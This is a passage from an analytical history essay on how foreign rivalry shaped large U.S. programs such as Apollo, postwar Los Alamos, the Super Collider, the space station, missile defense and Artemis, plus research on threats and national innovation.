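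Defending a half-finished project is easier than starting another. Canceling Apollo in 1967 would have wasted the billions already spent and conceded the race, while canceling a Mars probe that existed mainly on paper sacrificed relatively little. Kennedy had made a similar point to Webb in 1963, saying that everyone in the middle of a trip asks why they are making it, but at the end "they may be glad we made it".

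### When the money peaked

Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* reconstructed the program's spending from NASA's budget papers. The table shows these figures beside NASA's total budgets from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*, in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. Fiscal years then began in July of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | NASA | Apollo | Apollo rockets and spacecraft | Apollo construction |
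|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1,825 | 881 | 468 | 252 |
| 1963 | 3,673 | 2,001 | 1,122 | 561 |
| 1964 | 5,100 | 3,173 | 2,140 | 638 |
| 1965 | 5,250 | 3,197 | 2,444 | 215 |
| 1966 | 5,175 | 3,334 | 2,744 | 29 |
| 1967 | 4,966 | 3,375 | 2,649 | 45 |
| 1968 | 4,587 | 3,005 | 2,010 | 21 |
| 1969 | 3,991 | 2,454 | 1,491 | 0 |
| 1970 | 3,746 | 1,934 | 1,266 | 0 |

Apollo received $1.1 billion in fiscal 1971, $775 million in 1972 and a final $180 million in 1973. Before adjusting for inflation, its funding was highest in fiscal 1967, but it had risen only about 1 percent from 1966, less than prices had. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* therefore puts the peak in 1966, three years before the first landing. NASA's total budget had peaked a year earlier, in fiscal 1965. By fiscal 1971 it had fallen by almost half after inflation, according to *Space Activities of the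 U.S. Government*.

### Four explanations for the decline

Better relations with Moscow do not explain the timing of the decline well. The two governments signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests in August 1963, and NASA's budget grew by 39 percent that fiscal year and rose slightly the next. It began to shrink in fiscal 1966, as the United States was going to war against North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

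Americans did become less afraid of losing the space race. By 1966 many people, including Johnson, thought the United States was catching up with the Soviet Union or had already passed it. This change fits the start of the decline in support for Apollo better, but the race was not over. The Soviet Union was still building its own Moon rocket, the N1, and in 1968 NASA's managers had strong evidence, much of it classified, that the Soviet program was making progress again and might soon send people around the Moon.

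The news changed NASA's flight plans. The lunar lander was late, so George Low, who now managed the spacecraft, proposed sending the next crew around the Moon without it, partly to get there before the Soviets. Apollo 8 made the trip that December. Yet Apollo's budget fell by $551 million in fiscal 1969 and by another $520 million in 1970. Congress had settled much of the 1969 budget before the evidence had its full effect, and secret intelligence could not alarm voters as Gagarin's flight had. Still, by 1968 the Soviet threat was affecting NASA's flight schedule much more than its funding.

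Competition from Vietnam and domestic spending fits the timing of the decline in support well. The war was expanding steadily by 1965, just as Johnson was paying for the Great Society. Launius quotes Newsweek saying that next to the war and the condition of the poor, space flight seemed "an embarrassing national self-indulgence". Lambright also blames these pressures for weakening Apollo's coalition. But Apollo's own budget kept rising slightly until fiscal 1967, and when Congress looked for savings that year, it cut the follow-on programs. Competition for money therefore explains why NASA got no second Apollo better than it explains the fall in spending on the first.

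Most of that fall was normal. Spending on construction peaked in fiscal 1964, on rockets in 1966 and on spacecraft in 1967, which is roughly the order in which NASA needed to pay for them. Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt (1976), in *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968*, attribute the lower costs of 1967 and 1968 to the shift from development to operations. From fiscal 1966 to 1969, the drop in Apollo's spending equaled about three-quarters of the drop in NASA's whole budget. Much of this drop would have happened however much Congress feared the Soviet Union, because NASA had already built the launch pads. The falling budget is therefore weak evidence of falling support for the landing.

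Apollo needed fewer engineers and less money as construction progressed, but this doesn't explain why NASA as a whole shrank. NASA would have moved both to another large project if one had been approved. None had been, because Kennedy had asked only for one landing before 1970, and nobody in power had set a further goal by 1966 or 1967, when NASA could see how it might achieve the landing.

The Harvard Crimson had argued in November 1963 that the administration had publicized only the landing, although NASA also wanted to develop large rockets and learn to live in space. The agency now had no accepted reason to do anything beyond the landing.

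### The landings NASA canceled

NASA had planned ten landings, Apollo 11 through Apollo 20. In January 1970 it canceled the last of them so that a Moon rocket could launch Skylab, a space station. That April an oxygen tank ruptured on Apollo 13 and nearly killed the crew. In September NASA canceled two more landings to save money. Six crews had landed by the time the program ended in December 1972.

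The normal fall in development spending can't explain the decisions to cancel the remaining Moon landings. NASA had already developed the spacecraft and bought the rockets, parts of which are now in museums. Another landing would therefore have cost far less than the first.

The cancelled Apollo missions might have been among the most scientifically useful. After Apollo 11, NASA increasingly planned its missions around research. The crew of Apollo 15 drove an electric car seventeen miles across the Moon's surface, and Apollo 17 carried a professional geologist. But scientific value had never been the reason for spending billions on human spaceflight, and after July 1969 there was no longer a race with the Soviet Union to justify it.

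Everyone would recognize a Moon landing as a win. This clear endpoint helped Apollo in the difficult years, when Congress could see exactly what it would lose by stopping, but it also meant that success removed the main reason to continue. An arms race has no such endpoint, since a government can always find a reason to build more missiles, as the United States did after it learned there was no missile gap.

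Webb, who had argued in 1962 against tying NASA to a single landing, was probably right about what would happen to support afterward. A program with a broader goal might have lasted longer, but it might also have received much less money, because Kennedy was paying to beat the Soviets.

President Nixon had no comparable reason to spend. In 1972 he approved the Space Shuttle, which Lambright calls his minimal option for keeping astronauts flying. Officials weighed the Shuttle's costs against its benefits. Lambright says this kind of calculation played no part in Kennedy's choice of the Moon. In 1973 NASA told Congress that Apollo needed no money for fiscal 1974 because its "planned objectives" had been accomplished.

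## Programs after the rival disappeared

Apollo lost support while the Soviet Union was still trying to reach the Moon. Other American programs outlived the enemy or rival that had justified them. After Japan surrendered in August 1945, and again after the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, officials had to find new reasons to continue work already under way, and they did not always succeed.

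### Los Alamos after the war

The atomic bomb project continued after its leaders learned that Germany had no bomb, but it nearly collapsed after Japan was defeated. The staff at Los Alamos fell from a wartime peak of 3,000 to about 1,000 by October 1945, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*. Many scientists had left universities and companies to help win the war, and now they wanted to go back. Neither the government nor the University of California, which ran the laboratory, had a peacetime plan for it.

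The people who remained disagreed about what the laboratory was for. The Manhattan District's history of the period mentions some who wanted to make it a monument and others who wanted it to do only peaceful research. A third group thought it had to go on making bombs.

General Groves tried to "hold the line" until Congress decided who would control atomic energy. He closed the least useful uranium plants at Oak Ridge. At Hanford, the graphite in the three plutonium reactors was swelling and bending the tubes inside, so in March 1946 the Army put one reactor on standby and ran the other two at lower power.

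The Department of Energy's *Postscript* explains why this endangered even the bombs the country already had. A plutonium bomb used polonium from Hanford to start its chain reaction, and half of any supply decays in 138 days. After a year without production, only about 16 percent would be left. The Army also concluded that Los Alamos had lost the ability to keep plutonium bombs ready for use. For a time it concentrated on the Hiroshima design, which wasted much uranium.

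Norris Bradbury, who replaced Oppenheimer as director in October 1945, argued that the United States needed to keep developing bombs to have a strong position in international negotiations. The Department of Energy's *Los Alamos After the War* quotes him telling the staff that another test "might even be FUN". In July 1946 the laboratory helped explode two bombs among ships at Bikini, in the Pacific. The tests took about an eighth of the staff's time, but they gave people something definite to do. Bradbury had also announced in May that the laboratory would stop paying in September for departing employees' trips home. This forced undecided people to choose whether to stay, and the staff stopped shrinking.

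In August 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the following January. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, describes Los Alamos at that point as "but a shell of the wartime organization". On 3 April 1947 the commissioners gave President Truman a report with a blank where the number of available bombs should have been. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, said the number aloud, and Truman was visibly shocked. The report continued, "None of these bombs is assembled." The civilian teams that used to assemble bombs had broken up, and the Army had not finished training replacements.

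Military planners thought they needed about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) shows that the stockpile was far short of that number.

| Year | Weapons in the American stockpile |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
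| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |
| 1951 | 438 |
| 1952 | 841 |

The end of the war explains why so many people left, but only partly explains why the government took so long to rebuild. Wellerstein, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, puts part of the blame on wartime secrecy. Very few people had been allowed to think about what should happen after the war, so the United States came out of it without a coherent policy on atomic energy. The Army was also reluctant to use its wartime authority for long-term projects when a civilian agency might soon replace it.

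### A revival before the Soviet bomb

The American program began to revive early in 1947, when the commission's scientific advisers met to decide what the commission should do first. The number of American bombs nearly quadrupled in 1948, so the revival was under way before the Soviet bomb test of August 1949.

Oppenheimer, who chaired the advisers, hoped to give high priority to reactors that could generate electricity. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, shared the hope but thought weapons had to come first because the international situation was dangerous. Nearly everyone agreed with him, though Hewlett and Duncan write that most of them chose weapons out of "a sense of duty, not enthusiasm". In the spring of 1948, Los Alamos tested new designs that, by the laboratory's account, significantly improved and expanded the stockpile.

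Growing rivalry with the Soviet Union was enough to restart the weapons program while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. The Soviet atomic test mattered more for the next decision, whether to build a hydrogen bomb. This weapon would get much of its energy from fusing light atoms and could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb.

A group under the physicist Edward Teller had studied the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos since the war. In October 1949 Oppenheimer's committee recommended against an all-out effort to build one, and Lilienthal also had strong reservations. Truman overruled them. On 31 January 1950 he announced that he had directed the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on "all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman, 1950, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen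 Bomb*).

Truman, like Kennedy in 1961, already had a proposal when the shock came, but nobody yet knew how to make a hydrogen bomb work. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician, worked out how in 1951. Los Alamos exploded its first full-scale device on 1 November 1952.

Most of the money came after North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. Twelve days later, in *Statement by the President Regarding a Request for Supplemental Appropriations*, Truman asked Congress for $260 million more for plants to carry out his January directive. On 25 July he asked the DuPont company to build a new site to produce plutonium and tritium, a material for the hydrogen bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum. The war began too late to explain the January decision, but it makes it impossible to know how much Congress would have spent on new plants in response to the Soviet test alone.

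### A collider and a space station

During the Cold War, President Ronald Reagan backed the Superconducting Super Collider, a planned 54-mile underground ring in Texas where physicists would collide protons to look for new particles, and the space station Freedom, a proposed laboratory in orbit. By 1993, both projects were far over their original budgets.

On 24 June 1993 the House of Representatives voted 280 to 150 to end the collider, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) bulletin *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993). AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993) reports that the space station had survived by a single vote earlier that week. The Senate still wanted the collider, so the House voted again on 19 October, 282 to 143, to instruct its negotiators to end the project. After the negotiators met two days later,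 J. Bennett Johnston, the collider's chief defender in the Senate, said, "The SSC as we know it is dead," according to AIP's *It's Over* (1993). Time's *The $2 Billion Hole* reports that the $2 billion of taxpayers' money had paid for some buildings and 14.7 miles of tunnel.

In *Good-bye to the SSC*, the historian of physics Daniel Kevles connects the collider's cancellation with the end of the Cold War. He argues that the atomic bomb gave American physicists access to public money "largely on faith", and that they kept receiving it for most of the next half century because physics was identified with national security. Although a collider has no military use, the physicists who wanted one belonged to the same profession as the people who designed weapons and advised the Pentagon. Once the Soviet Union was gone, politicians had less reason to keep that profession happy.

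The historians Michael Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb, who wrote a book on the collider, put more weight on the project's management. A summary of their research on Grantome, a database of research grants, says the immediate cause of the cancellation was a widespread belief in Congress that the project was out of control and would cost more than $10 billion. A lack of strong management during the first years in Texas was a major reason for the rising cost. *Tunnel Visions*, a review of the book in Physics Today, adds that the project lost expertise when the group that designed the collider handed it over to the laboratory that had to build it.

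The timing fits both explanations. The House first voted against the collider in June 1992, six months after the Soviet Union dissolved. By then the estimated cost had risen from $4 billion to as much as $11 billion, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. Opponents in 1993 talked mainly about the federal deficit. Representative Sherwood Boehlert told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that the project was "good science, but it is not priority science".

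The space station survived in 1993 even though the Cold War had ended and its budget was rising, so neither was enough to get a large project cancelled that year. Its cost was expected to reach $30 billion, almost three times the collider's, and its original purpose had been at least as closely tied to rivalry with the Soviet Union.

The station had a broader coalition behind it than the collider. According to AIP, it supported far more jobs, spread over more of the country. A spokesman for the collider complained that it was big enough to attract attention but too small for its jobs to protect it. The site selection also narrowed the collider's support. The Energy Department had received 43 bids, and once it picked a town near Dallas, legislators from the losing places could no longer hope to win the construction project.

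Europe, Japan and Canada had also signed an agreement in 1988 to join the station, so canceling it would have broken promises to allies. The Bush administration had hoped for up to $1.7 billion from abroad for the collider, but by June 1992 only India had made a firm commitment, of $50 million.

Riordan's emphasis has changed. According to its abstract, *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (Riordan, 2000) pays special attention to the end of the Cold War, which made reducing the deficit seem more urgent and changed the priorities of science policy. In *A bridge too far*, published in Physics Today in 2016, he concluded that the collider was too large and expensive for one nation to pursue mostly alone.

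Kevles is probably right that Congress would have tolerated more from the collider in 1985 than it did in 1993. But Congress spared the space station in the same week that it rejected the collider, so his explanation works only in combination with the others. A collider that still cost $4 billion, or that provided jobs in forty states, might well have survived the end of the Cold War.

### Russia joins the station

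The station gained its new purpose after coming closer than ever to cancellation. In early 1993 President Bill Clinton ordered NASA to design a cheaper version, and his administration began talks with Russia about taking part. In September, Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed a declaration on building a station together.

Russia had useful experience from years of keeping cosmonauts on its space station, Mir. It also had thousands of rocket engineers whom its government could hardly pay, and American officials worried that they might sell their skills to countries trying to build long-range missiles. The partnership gave the engineers other work. Russia also agreed to follow international guidelines on missile exports and to limit a deal to supply rocket technology to India. NASA agreed to pay Russia $400 million, partly for American stays aboard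 Mir.

With Russia as a partner, supporters could now defend the space station as part of American foreign policy. In June 1994 the House rejected another attempt to cancel it, 278 to 155. The station had survived by one vote a year earlier, but Russia's role was still unsettled then, so the partnership can't account for that result. It probably did help widen the margin to 123 votes. The cheaper design and harder lobbying by the White House also helped, and there is no good way to separate their effects.

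To get this support, NASA had to depend on Russia, which was in financial trouble. The Russian module that would house the first crews reached orbit about two years late, in July 2000. The first crew moved in that November, and people have lived on the station ever since. The partnership continued even after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, partly because neither side could easily run its half without the other.

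### Missile defense without the Soviet Union

Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to shoot down nuclear missiles, in March 1983. Critics called it Star Wars. It was meant to protect the United States from a Soviet attack with thousands of warheads. Its budget grew from about $1.4 billion in fiscal 1985 to about $4.1 billion in fiscal 1992.

President George H. W. Bush changed the goal of the Strategic Defense Initiative in January 1991, eleven months before the Soviet Union dissolved. The new system would stop only a limited attack, such as an accidental launch or a few missiles from a smaller country. The Gulf War had just begun, and Iraq was firing Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. One of them killed 28 American soldiers in February. Congress passed a law that year calling for a limited missile defense of the United States.

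In May 1993 Clinton's defense secretary, Les Aspin, declared the Star Wars era over. He renamed the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization and made protecting troops from short-range missiles its main task. Its budget was about $2.8 billion in fiscal 1994, almost a third less than two years before. Much of the work on space-based weapons ended.

The program then recovered without a rival as large as the Soviet Union. In 1995 American intelligence agencies estimated that over the next fifteen years no country besides the major nuclear powers would develop a missile that could reach the mainland United States. Republicans in Congress, who wanted a national missile defense, rejected the estimate and set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld. The commission reported in July 1998 that North Korea or Iran could threaten the United States within about five years of deciding to do so. Six weeks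 later, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan.

Missile defense got about $7.8 billion in fiscal 2002, more than in any year of the Cold War even after adjusting for inflation. The United States left the treaty that limited such defenses in June 2002 and placed its first interceptors in Alaska in 2004. North Korea did not test a missile that could reach the American mainland until 2017. Supporters of missile defense had often treated the commission's short timeline as a forecast, though the commission had described only what could happen.

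Stopping missiles was a more adaptable goal than landing on the Moon. Any country with missiles could replace the Soviet Union as the reason for the program, and managers could switch from space weapons to ground interceptors without changing the program's purpose. In 2025 President Donald Trump revived something close to Reagan's version with Golden Dome, a project meant to defend the United States against missiles from Russia and China as well as smaller states.

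### The ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that each crisis ratchets up the size of the state, leaving it permanently larger than it would otherwise have been. Governments quickly take on new powers and raise spending when a war or depression begins, then retreat only partway when it ends. Agencies and contractors lobby to keep what they have, and people get used to a government that does more.

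A crude way to test this on a single program is to calculate the share of its increase that survived. If B is the program's size before the crisis, P its size at the peak and A its size afterward, that share is (A − B)/(P − B). It is 0 if the program returned to its old size and 1 if it kept the whole increase.

Los Alamos did not exist before the war. It grew to 3,000 people and then shrank to about 1,000, keeping about a third of its growth. Annual funding for missile defense rose from perhaps $1 billion before Reagan's program to $4.1 billion, then fell to $2.8 billion. That program kept nearly 60 percent of its increase, before adjusting for inflation, while the collider kept none.

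The U.S. nuclear stockpile shrank sharply after the Cold War but did not return to its early size. According to the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), it peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967. It held 22,217 when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, 13,708 in 1992 and 3,748 in 2023, not counting retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. By 2023, less than 12 percent of the growth from 1949 to 1967 remained, but the stockpile was still about twenty-two times as large as the 170 warheads of 1949, the year of the first Soviet test.

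Rivalry within the American armed forces helps explain both the growth and the decline. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, argues that the services competed for nuclear missions because nuclear weapons were the most desirable weapons to have. In the mid-1950s an Army general told Congress that the Army alone needed 151,000 of them. By the early 1990s many commanders had decided that nuclear weapons were too hard to guard and could not realistically be used, and the Army gave them up entirely. Higgs's mechanism depends on organizations wanting to keep what a crisis gave them, so it no longer applied to the Army's nuclear weapons.

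These comparisons are somewhat unfair to Higgs, because he was writing about the whole government and cared more about its powers than about any one budget. His theory fits powers better than budgets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned wartime controls over nuclear materials and information into peacetime law, and the Atomic Energy Commission kept its authority while its laboratories were half empty. When the Soviet rivalry grew, the commission was ready to expand.

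Missile defense kept the most money, but it is weaker evidence for the ratchet than it looks. Lobbying and habit may have kept it funded through the 1990s. The large increase after 2001 came from new fears and a new president, who might have started such a program even if Reagan had not.

### Artemis and the race with China

NASA is trying to return astronauts to the Moon through its Artemis program, and American officials again describe this as a race, now with China, which plans to land its own astronauts there by 2030. In December 2025 Trump ordered NASA to return Americans to the Moon by 2028 and to start building a permanent outpost by 2030.

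Congress ordered NASA to build Artemis's rocket, the Space Launch System, nine years before Vice President Mike Pence warned in 2019 that the United States was in a new space race. The 2010 order came after President Barack Obama moved to cancel an earlier lunar program. It required NASA to use the Space Shuttle's contracts and workforce where practicable, which kept jobs in the states that had built the Shuttle. NASA named the lunar program Artemis in 2019.

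In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting NASA's budget from $24.8 billion to $18.8 billion. It still requested more money for human exploration, with the stated aim of beating China back to the Moon. But it wanted to retire the Space Launch System rocket and Orion capsule after the first landing and cancel Gateway, a planned station near the Moon. Competition with China protected the first landing, but not the hardware NASA was building for later ones.

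In July 2025 Congress approved about $10 billion extra for NASA, including $4.1 billion for rockets for later missions and $2.6 billion for Gateway. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, home of NASA's center for human spaceflight, led the effort and used China as one of his main arguments. In January 2026 Congress gave NASA $24.4 billion for the fiscal year, rejecting nearly all of a proposed cut.

Congress also restored most of the money for space science, which the White House had asked to cut by almost half. Few legislators defended a telescope as a way to beat China, so Congress must have protected much of NASA's budget for other reasons. In January 2026, Congress declined to keep funding Mars Sample Return, whose estimated cost had reached $11 billion, even though China plans to launch its own mission to collect Martian rocks around 2028.

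Four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II in April 2026, the first people to go there since 1972. Landing has been harder, and NASA missed the 2024 target it had in 2019. In September 2025 a former NASA administrator, Jim Bridenstine, told the Senate that the United States was unlikely to land before China unless something changed. The next month the acting administrator, Sean Duffy, said he would let other companies compete with SpaceX, whose lander was late.

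In February 2026 NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, made the third Artemis mission a test in Earth orbit and moved the first landing to the fourth mission, in 2028. He cited Chinese competition as a reason to fly more often. In March he paused work on Gateway to focus on a lunar surface base, eight months after Congress funded Gateway partly by citing competition with China. In April, the month Artemis II flew, the White House again asked for about $18.8 billion for NASA.

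By the spring of 2026, competition with China had made it hard for either party to abandon the Moon and had helped supporters of particular machines defend them. But it had not led to spending on the scale that followed Gagarin's flight. NASA received about 0.35 percent of federal spending, roughly a tenth of its share in 1966.

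## Testing the claim across countries and programs

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are poor evidence about whether a foreign enemy helps a crash program succeed, because people choose them as examples knowing that both succeeded. Suppose that governments with a foreign enemy start 100 crash programs and 30 succeed, while governments without one start ten and three succeed. The success rate is 30 percent in both cases, so having an enemy did not make success more likely. But 30 of the 33 successes, about 91 percent, came from governments with an enemy. Someone who studied only the successes would wrongly conclude that enemies help programs succeed.

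The enemy in this example might still help programs start. To find out, we would also have to count the threatened governments that did not start a crash program, such as Germany, which did not start one for the atomic bomb in 1942. Those cases are easy to miss because they usually leave nothing to preserve.

A fairer test needs programs from four groups.

| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign threat or rival | Manhattan Project, Apollo | Soviet N1 Moon rocket, American nuclear-powered aircraft |
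| No foreign enemy | Human Genome Project, smallpox eradication | Malaria eradication, the Texas collider after 1991 |

The World Health Organization (WHO) set out to eradicate malaria in 1955 and gave up the goal in 1969, after mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide DDT and donors had lost interest. A few cases in each group can't show how often threatened programs succeed, but they can provide exceptions to the claims that a threat is necessary or sufficient.

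### Threats and patents

Comparing whole countries avoids the problem of picking famous projects. Taylor measures a country's innovation by its patents per person, giving more weight to patents that later patents cite, because important inventions tend to be cited more.

Most scholars explain national differences in innovation by domestic institutions, such as patent law, research subsidies and universities. Taylor (2007) objected in *National Innovation Rates* that after decades of research, scholars still did not agree on which institutions matter. He also listed 20 countries that had been stable democracies for at least thirty years without becoming top innovators, including Botswana, India, Italy and Norway.

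His theory of creative insecurity instead emphasizes the balance between foreign threats and domestic conflicts. A country under threat from abroad can use new technology to make its own weapons or to earn foreign currency for strategic imports.

To estimate this balance, Taylor counts dependence on imported food and energy, along with recent foreign conflict, as signs of external threat. He counts frequent strikes, high inequality and a recent civil war as signs of domestic tension. He places each country on a scale from 1, where domestic tensions dominate, to 5, where external threats do, and compares its position with its innovation rate from 1970 to 2010. He is especially interested in Finland, Israel, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, which all became innovative quickly and had reason to fear a neighbor.

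Taylor also reports simpler correlations for 1975 to 1995. He sorts international disputes by how far they went, from no military action through threats, displays of force and uses of force to war. More serious disputes go with higher innovation rates, but the relationship is modest. The scale of his chart ends at 0.35, and even a correlation that high would account for only about 12 percent of the differences in innovation rates between countries.

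Some of Taylor's indicators could also affect innovation in ways unrelated to foreign threat. A civil war closes laboratories and drives scientists abroad. A country that has grown rich by exporting electronics can afford to import its food, in which case innovation would be causing the food imports that are treated as a threat.

Brummer (2022), in *Innovation and Threats*, a study in the journal Defence and Peace Economics, used regressions to compare threatened and unthreatened countries. His main measure of threat does not require a dispute to have happened. For each country, he takes the other states that matter to its security and keeps those whose alliances are unlike its own. He then uses their combined power as the threat:

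T = the sum of C for every relevant state with S below 0.775

C is a state's share of world power, averaged over six demographic, economic and military measures. S measures how similar two countries' alliances are, and its median is 0.775, according to the notes to *Innovation and Threats*. A country facing two unfriendly states with 10 and 3 percent of world power would therefore have a threat score of 0.13.

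Brummer found that countries with higher threat scores produced more innovation, and that the result held for different periods and versions of the model. These countries also tended to produce more advanced military technology. His doctoral thesis, *International Relations and National Innovation* (Brummer, 2020), tested the main threat measure on data from 1974 to 2001 and two others, international crises and militarized disputes, on data up to 2008.

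These results support Taylor, but they provide little evidence of what leaders believed. A country's score is the same whether its government fears its neighbors or ignores them, and Brummer himself calls for research on perception. The missile gap would hardly have changed the American score, because it existed only in American estimates.

The results also do not settle whether threat leads to innovation or innovation leads to threat. Brummer concludes in his thesis that threats, alliances and innovation determine one another. For example, a country that invents better weapons can frighten its neighbors into arming, and would then have both a high innovation rate and a high threat score. Researchers can try to separate the two directions with a statistical model, but they cannot assign enemies to countries at random.

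### One country over time

Following a single country avoids some of the differences between countries such as Israel and Norway. In *Insecurity and Ambition*, Aum and Wang (2024) asked whether China tried harder to innovate when threats from abroad outweighed those at home. They examined China's innovation policies and its research and development (R&D) intensity, the share of the economy that goes to R&D. Georgia Tech's *What Drives China's Innovation Efforts in the Science and Technology Fields?* quotes their reason for studying effort instead of patents, which is that effort shows more directly how a country reacts to a threat. Effort is also closer to political priority, since a government can't increase invention simply by deciding to, as it can with spending.

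Aum and Wang found some support for creative insecurity. But China also raised its R&D intensity when external threats were falling and its internal security was stable, so they added a second motive, "creative ambition", the wish to expand China's power and influence abroad. One example is a program China launched in 2010 for emerging industries such as biotechnology, where it hoped to lead because no foreign company yet dominated.

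Adding ambition to the theory makes it fit China better but harder to test. The theory can then explain a rise in Chinese investment by insecurity when threats grow and by ambition when they recede. Only a fall in investment would count against both explanations, and China's R&D intensity has risen for most of the past three decades.

### Innovation without a government decision

National patent rates are also a very indirect measure of crash programs. The Manhattan Project's inventions were secret, so they could not have appeared in published patents at the time. A country's patent rate can also rise without any large project, because thousands of companies are improving their products.

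Companies seem to explain much of the response to foreign trouble. *Foreign Political Risk and Technological Change* (Flynn, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studied how American industries respond when political turmoil abroad threatens their imports, using yearly ratings of each country's political risk and data on where each industry bought its imports. When risk rose in a country an industry depended on, that industry took out more patents in the following years. Its patenting had not increased beforehand, which makes it less likely that innovation was causing the risk.

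Private inventors produced most of the increase. The effect was no stronger for technologies the US government had funded or for industries it considered critical. In a wider sample of countries, the response was much stronger when the risk came from a non-allied country. Governments also put up more trade barriers against non-allies that became unstable, so companies had good reason to prepare. XJTLU's *Geopolitical tensions push Chinese manufacturers to innovate, new research finds* (2026) describes a similar pattern among 958 Chinese companies from 2011 to 2022. Those with customers in riskier places spent relatively more on R&D.

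Threats may therefore lead to some innovation without government involvement. A company that expects to lose its supplier will look for a substitute even if no political leader calls for one.

Government spending can even reduce private innovation. *Crowding Out Innovation* (2026) finds that after unexpected increases in defense spending, companies spend less on R&D and later produce fewer, less novel and less valuable inventions. The drop is larger among companies that depend more on outside finance, which suggests that they are competing for money with a government that is borrowing more. A crash program could therefore succeed and still leave the country as a whole less innovative for a while, an effect that would not show up in a list of famous projects.

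### Two failures with a rival

The Soviet N1 rocket was about as tall as the one that carried Americans to the Moon. Its designer, Sergei Korolev, had been working on a large rocket since the beginning of the 1960s, but the Soviet leadership did not commit to a Moon landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy did. It also divided the work between Korolev, who was to land cosmonauts on the Moon, and a competing designer, Vladimir Chelomei, who was to fly them around it.

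Korolev had quarreled with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading builder of rocket engines, over which fuel to use, so he turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who designed aircraft engines and had little experience with large rockets. Kuznetsov's engines were fairly small, so the first stage needed 30 of them. The stage could fly only if the engines and their control system all worked together.

To save time and money, the Soviets never built a stand for test-firing the whole first stage of their Moon rocket. Early versions of the engine could be fired only once, so engineers tested a few from each batch and flew the rest untested. NASA fired every first stage of its Moon rocket on the ground before launch.

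Korolev died in January 1966. The first N1 flew in February 1969 and failed after about a minute. The second fell back onto its launch pad and destroyed it on 3 July, less than three weeks before the American landing. Two more launches failed in 1971 and 1972. Engineers had improved engines ready for a fifth attempt when the leadership stopped the program in 1974 and put Glushko in charge of Korolev's old organization.

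By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union had spent about 3.6 billion rubles on the rocket and the lunar spacecraft. That was roughly $4 billion at the official exchange rate, but the state set that rate, so it is a poor guide to what the program would have cost in the United States. The United States spent several times as much on Apollo.

Rivalry may have contributed to this failure. The Soviets skipped ground tests partly because they had started late and were trying to catch up. They then had to find the rocket's faults by launching it, and lost four rockets and a launch pad. A defender of the threat explanation could reply that Soviet leaders feared losing the Moon race less than Americans did, as their late decision and smaller budget suggest. But more money and an earlier start would not by themselves have ended the feud between Korolev and Glushko.

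The U.S. Army Air Forces began studying a nuclear-powered aircraft in 1946, when bombers could reach the Soviet Union only from nearby bases or by refueling on the way. A nuclear reactor could in principle keep a bomber in the air for days. It would heat the air passing through the jet engines, so the plane would burn no fuel in flight.

The crew needed heavy shielding from the reactor's radiation, and its weight left less capacity for bombs and required more power. A crash could also spread radioactive material. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission paid General Electric and Pratt & Whitney to develop different ways of carrying heat from the reactor to the engines. In Idaho, General Electric ran jet engines on heat from a reactor on the ground. A modified B-36 bomber made 47 flights with a small reactor on board, but the reactor never powered the plane.

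Meanwhile, engineers found other ways to reach the Soviet Union. Aerial refueling extended the range of ordinary bombers, and long-range missiles had no crew to shield from radiation. The Air Force kept changing what it wanted the nuclear plane to do. In December 1958 the magazine Aviation Week reported that the Soviets were already testing a nuclear-powered bomber. The report was false, and President Eisenhower said no intelligence supported it, but the plane's supporters in Congress used it to demand a faster American program.

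President Kennedy canceled the nuclear-powered aircraft on 28 March 1961. He told Congress that the project had taken nearly 15 years and about $1 billion, and that a militarily useful plane was "still very remote". In the same message he asked for more missiles and submarines, so he canceled the plane because he had found better ways to meet the Soviet threat, not because the threat had shrunk.

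Fear of the Soviet Union helped keep the nuclear aircraft program going long after engineers had discovered how hard the shielding problem was. This is some evidence that a threat can sustain support, even for the wrong machine. The same fear also gave Kennedy a reason to cancel the program once missiles could do the job.

### Two successes without an enemy

The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 with the goal of reading the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. Its American sponsors, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. Scientists in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China also took part. Some of the project's early American supporters had warned that Japan might take the lead in biotechnology, so there was an element of foreign competition. But Japan was an American ally and became a partner in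 the project.

The Human Genome Project gained a real competitor in May 1998, when the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, later named Celera, would read the genome in three years for $200 to $300 million. Celera would break the whole genome into random fragments, read them with new machines and use computers to put them back in order. It planned to charge for access to its database and to patent some genes. The leaders of the public project, who released their data daily for anyone to use, feared that a company would control basic knowledge about the human body.

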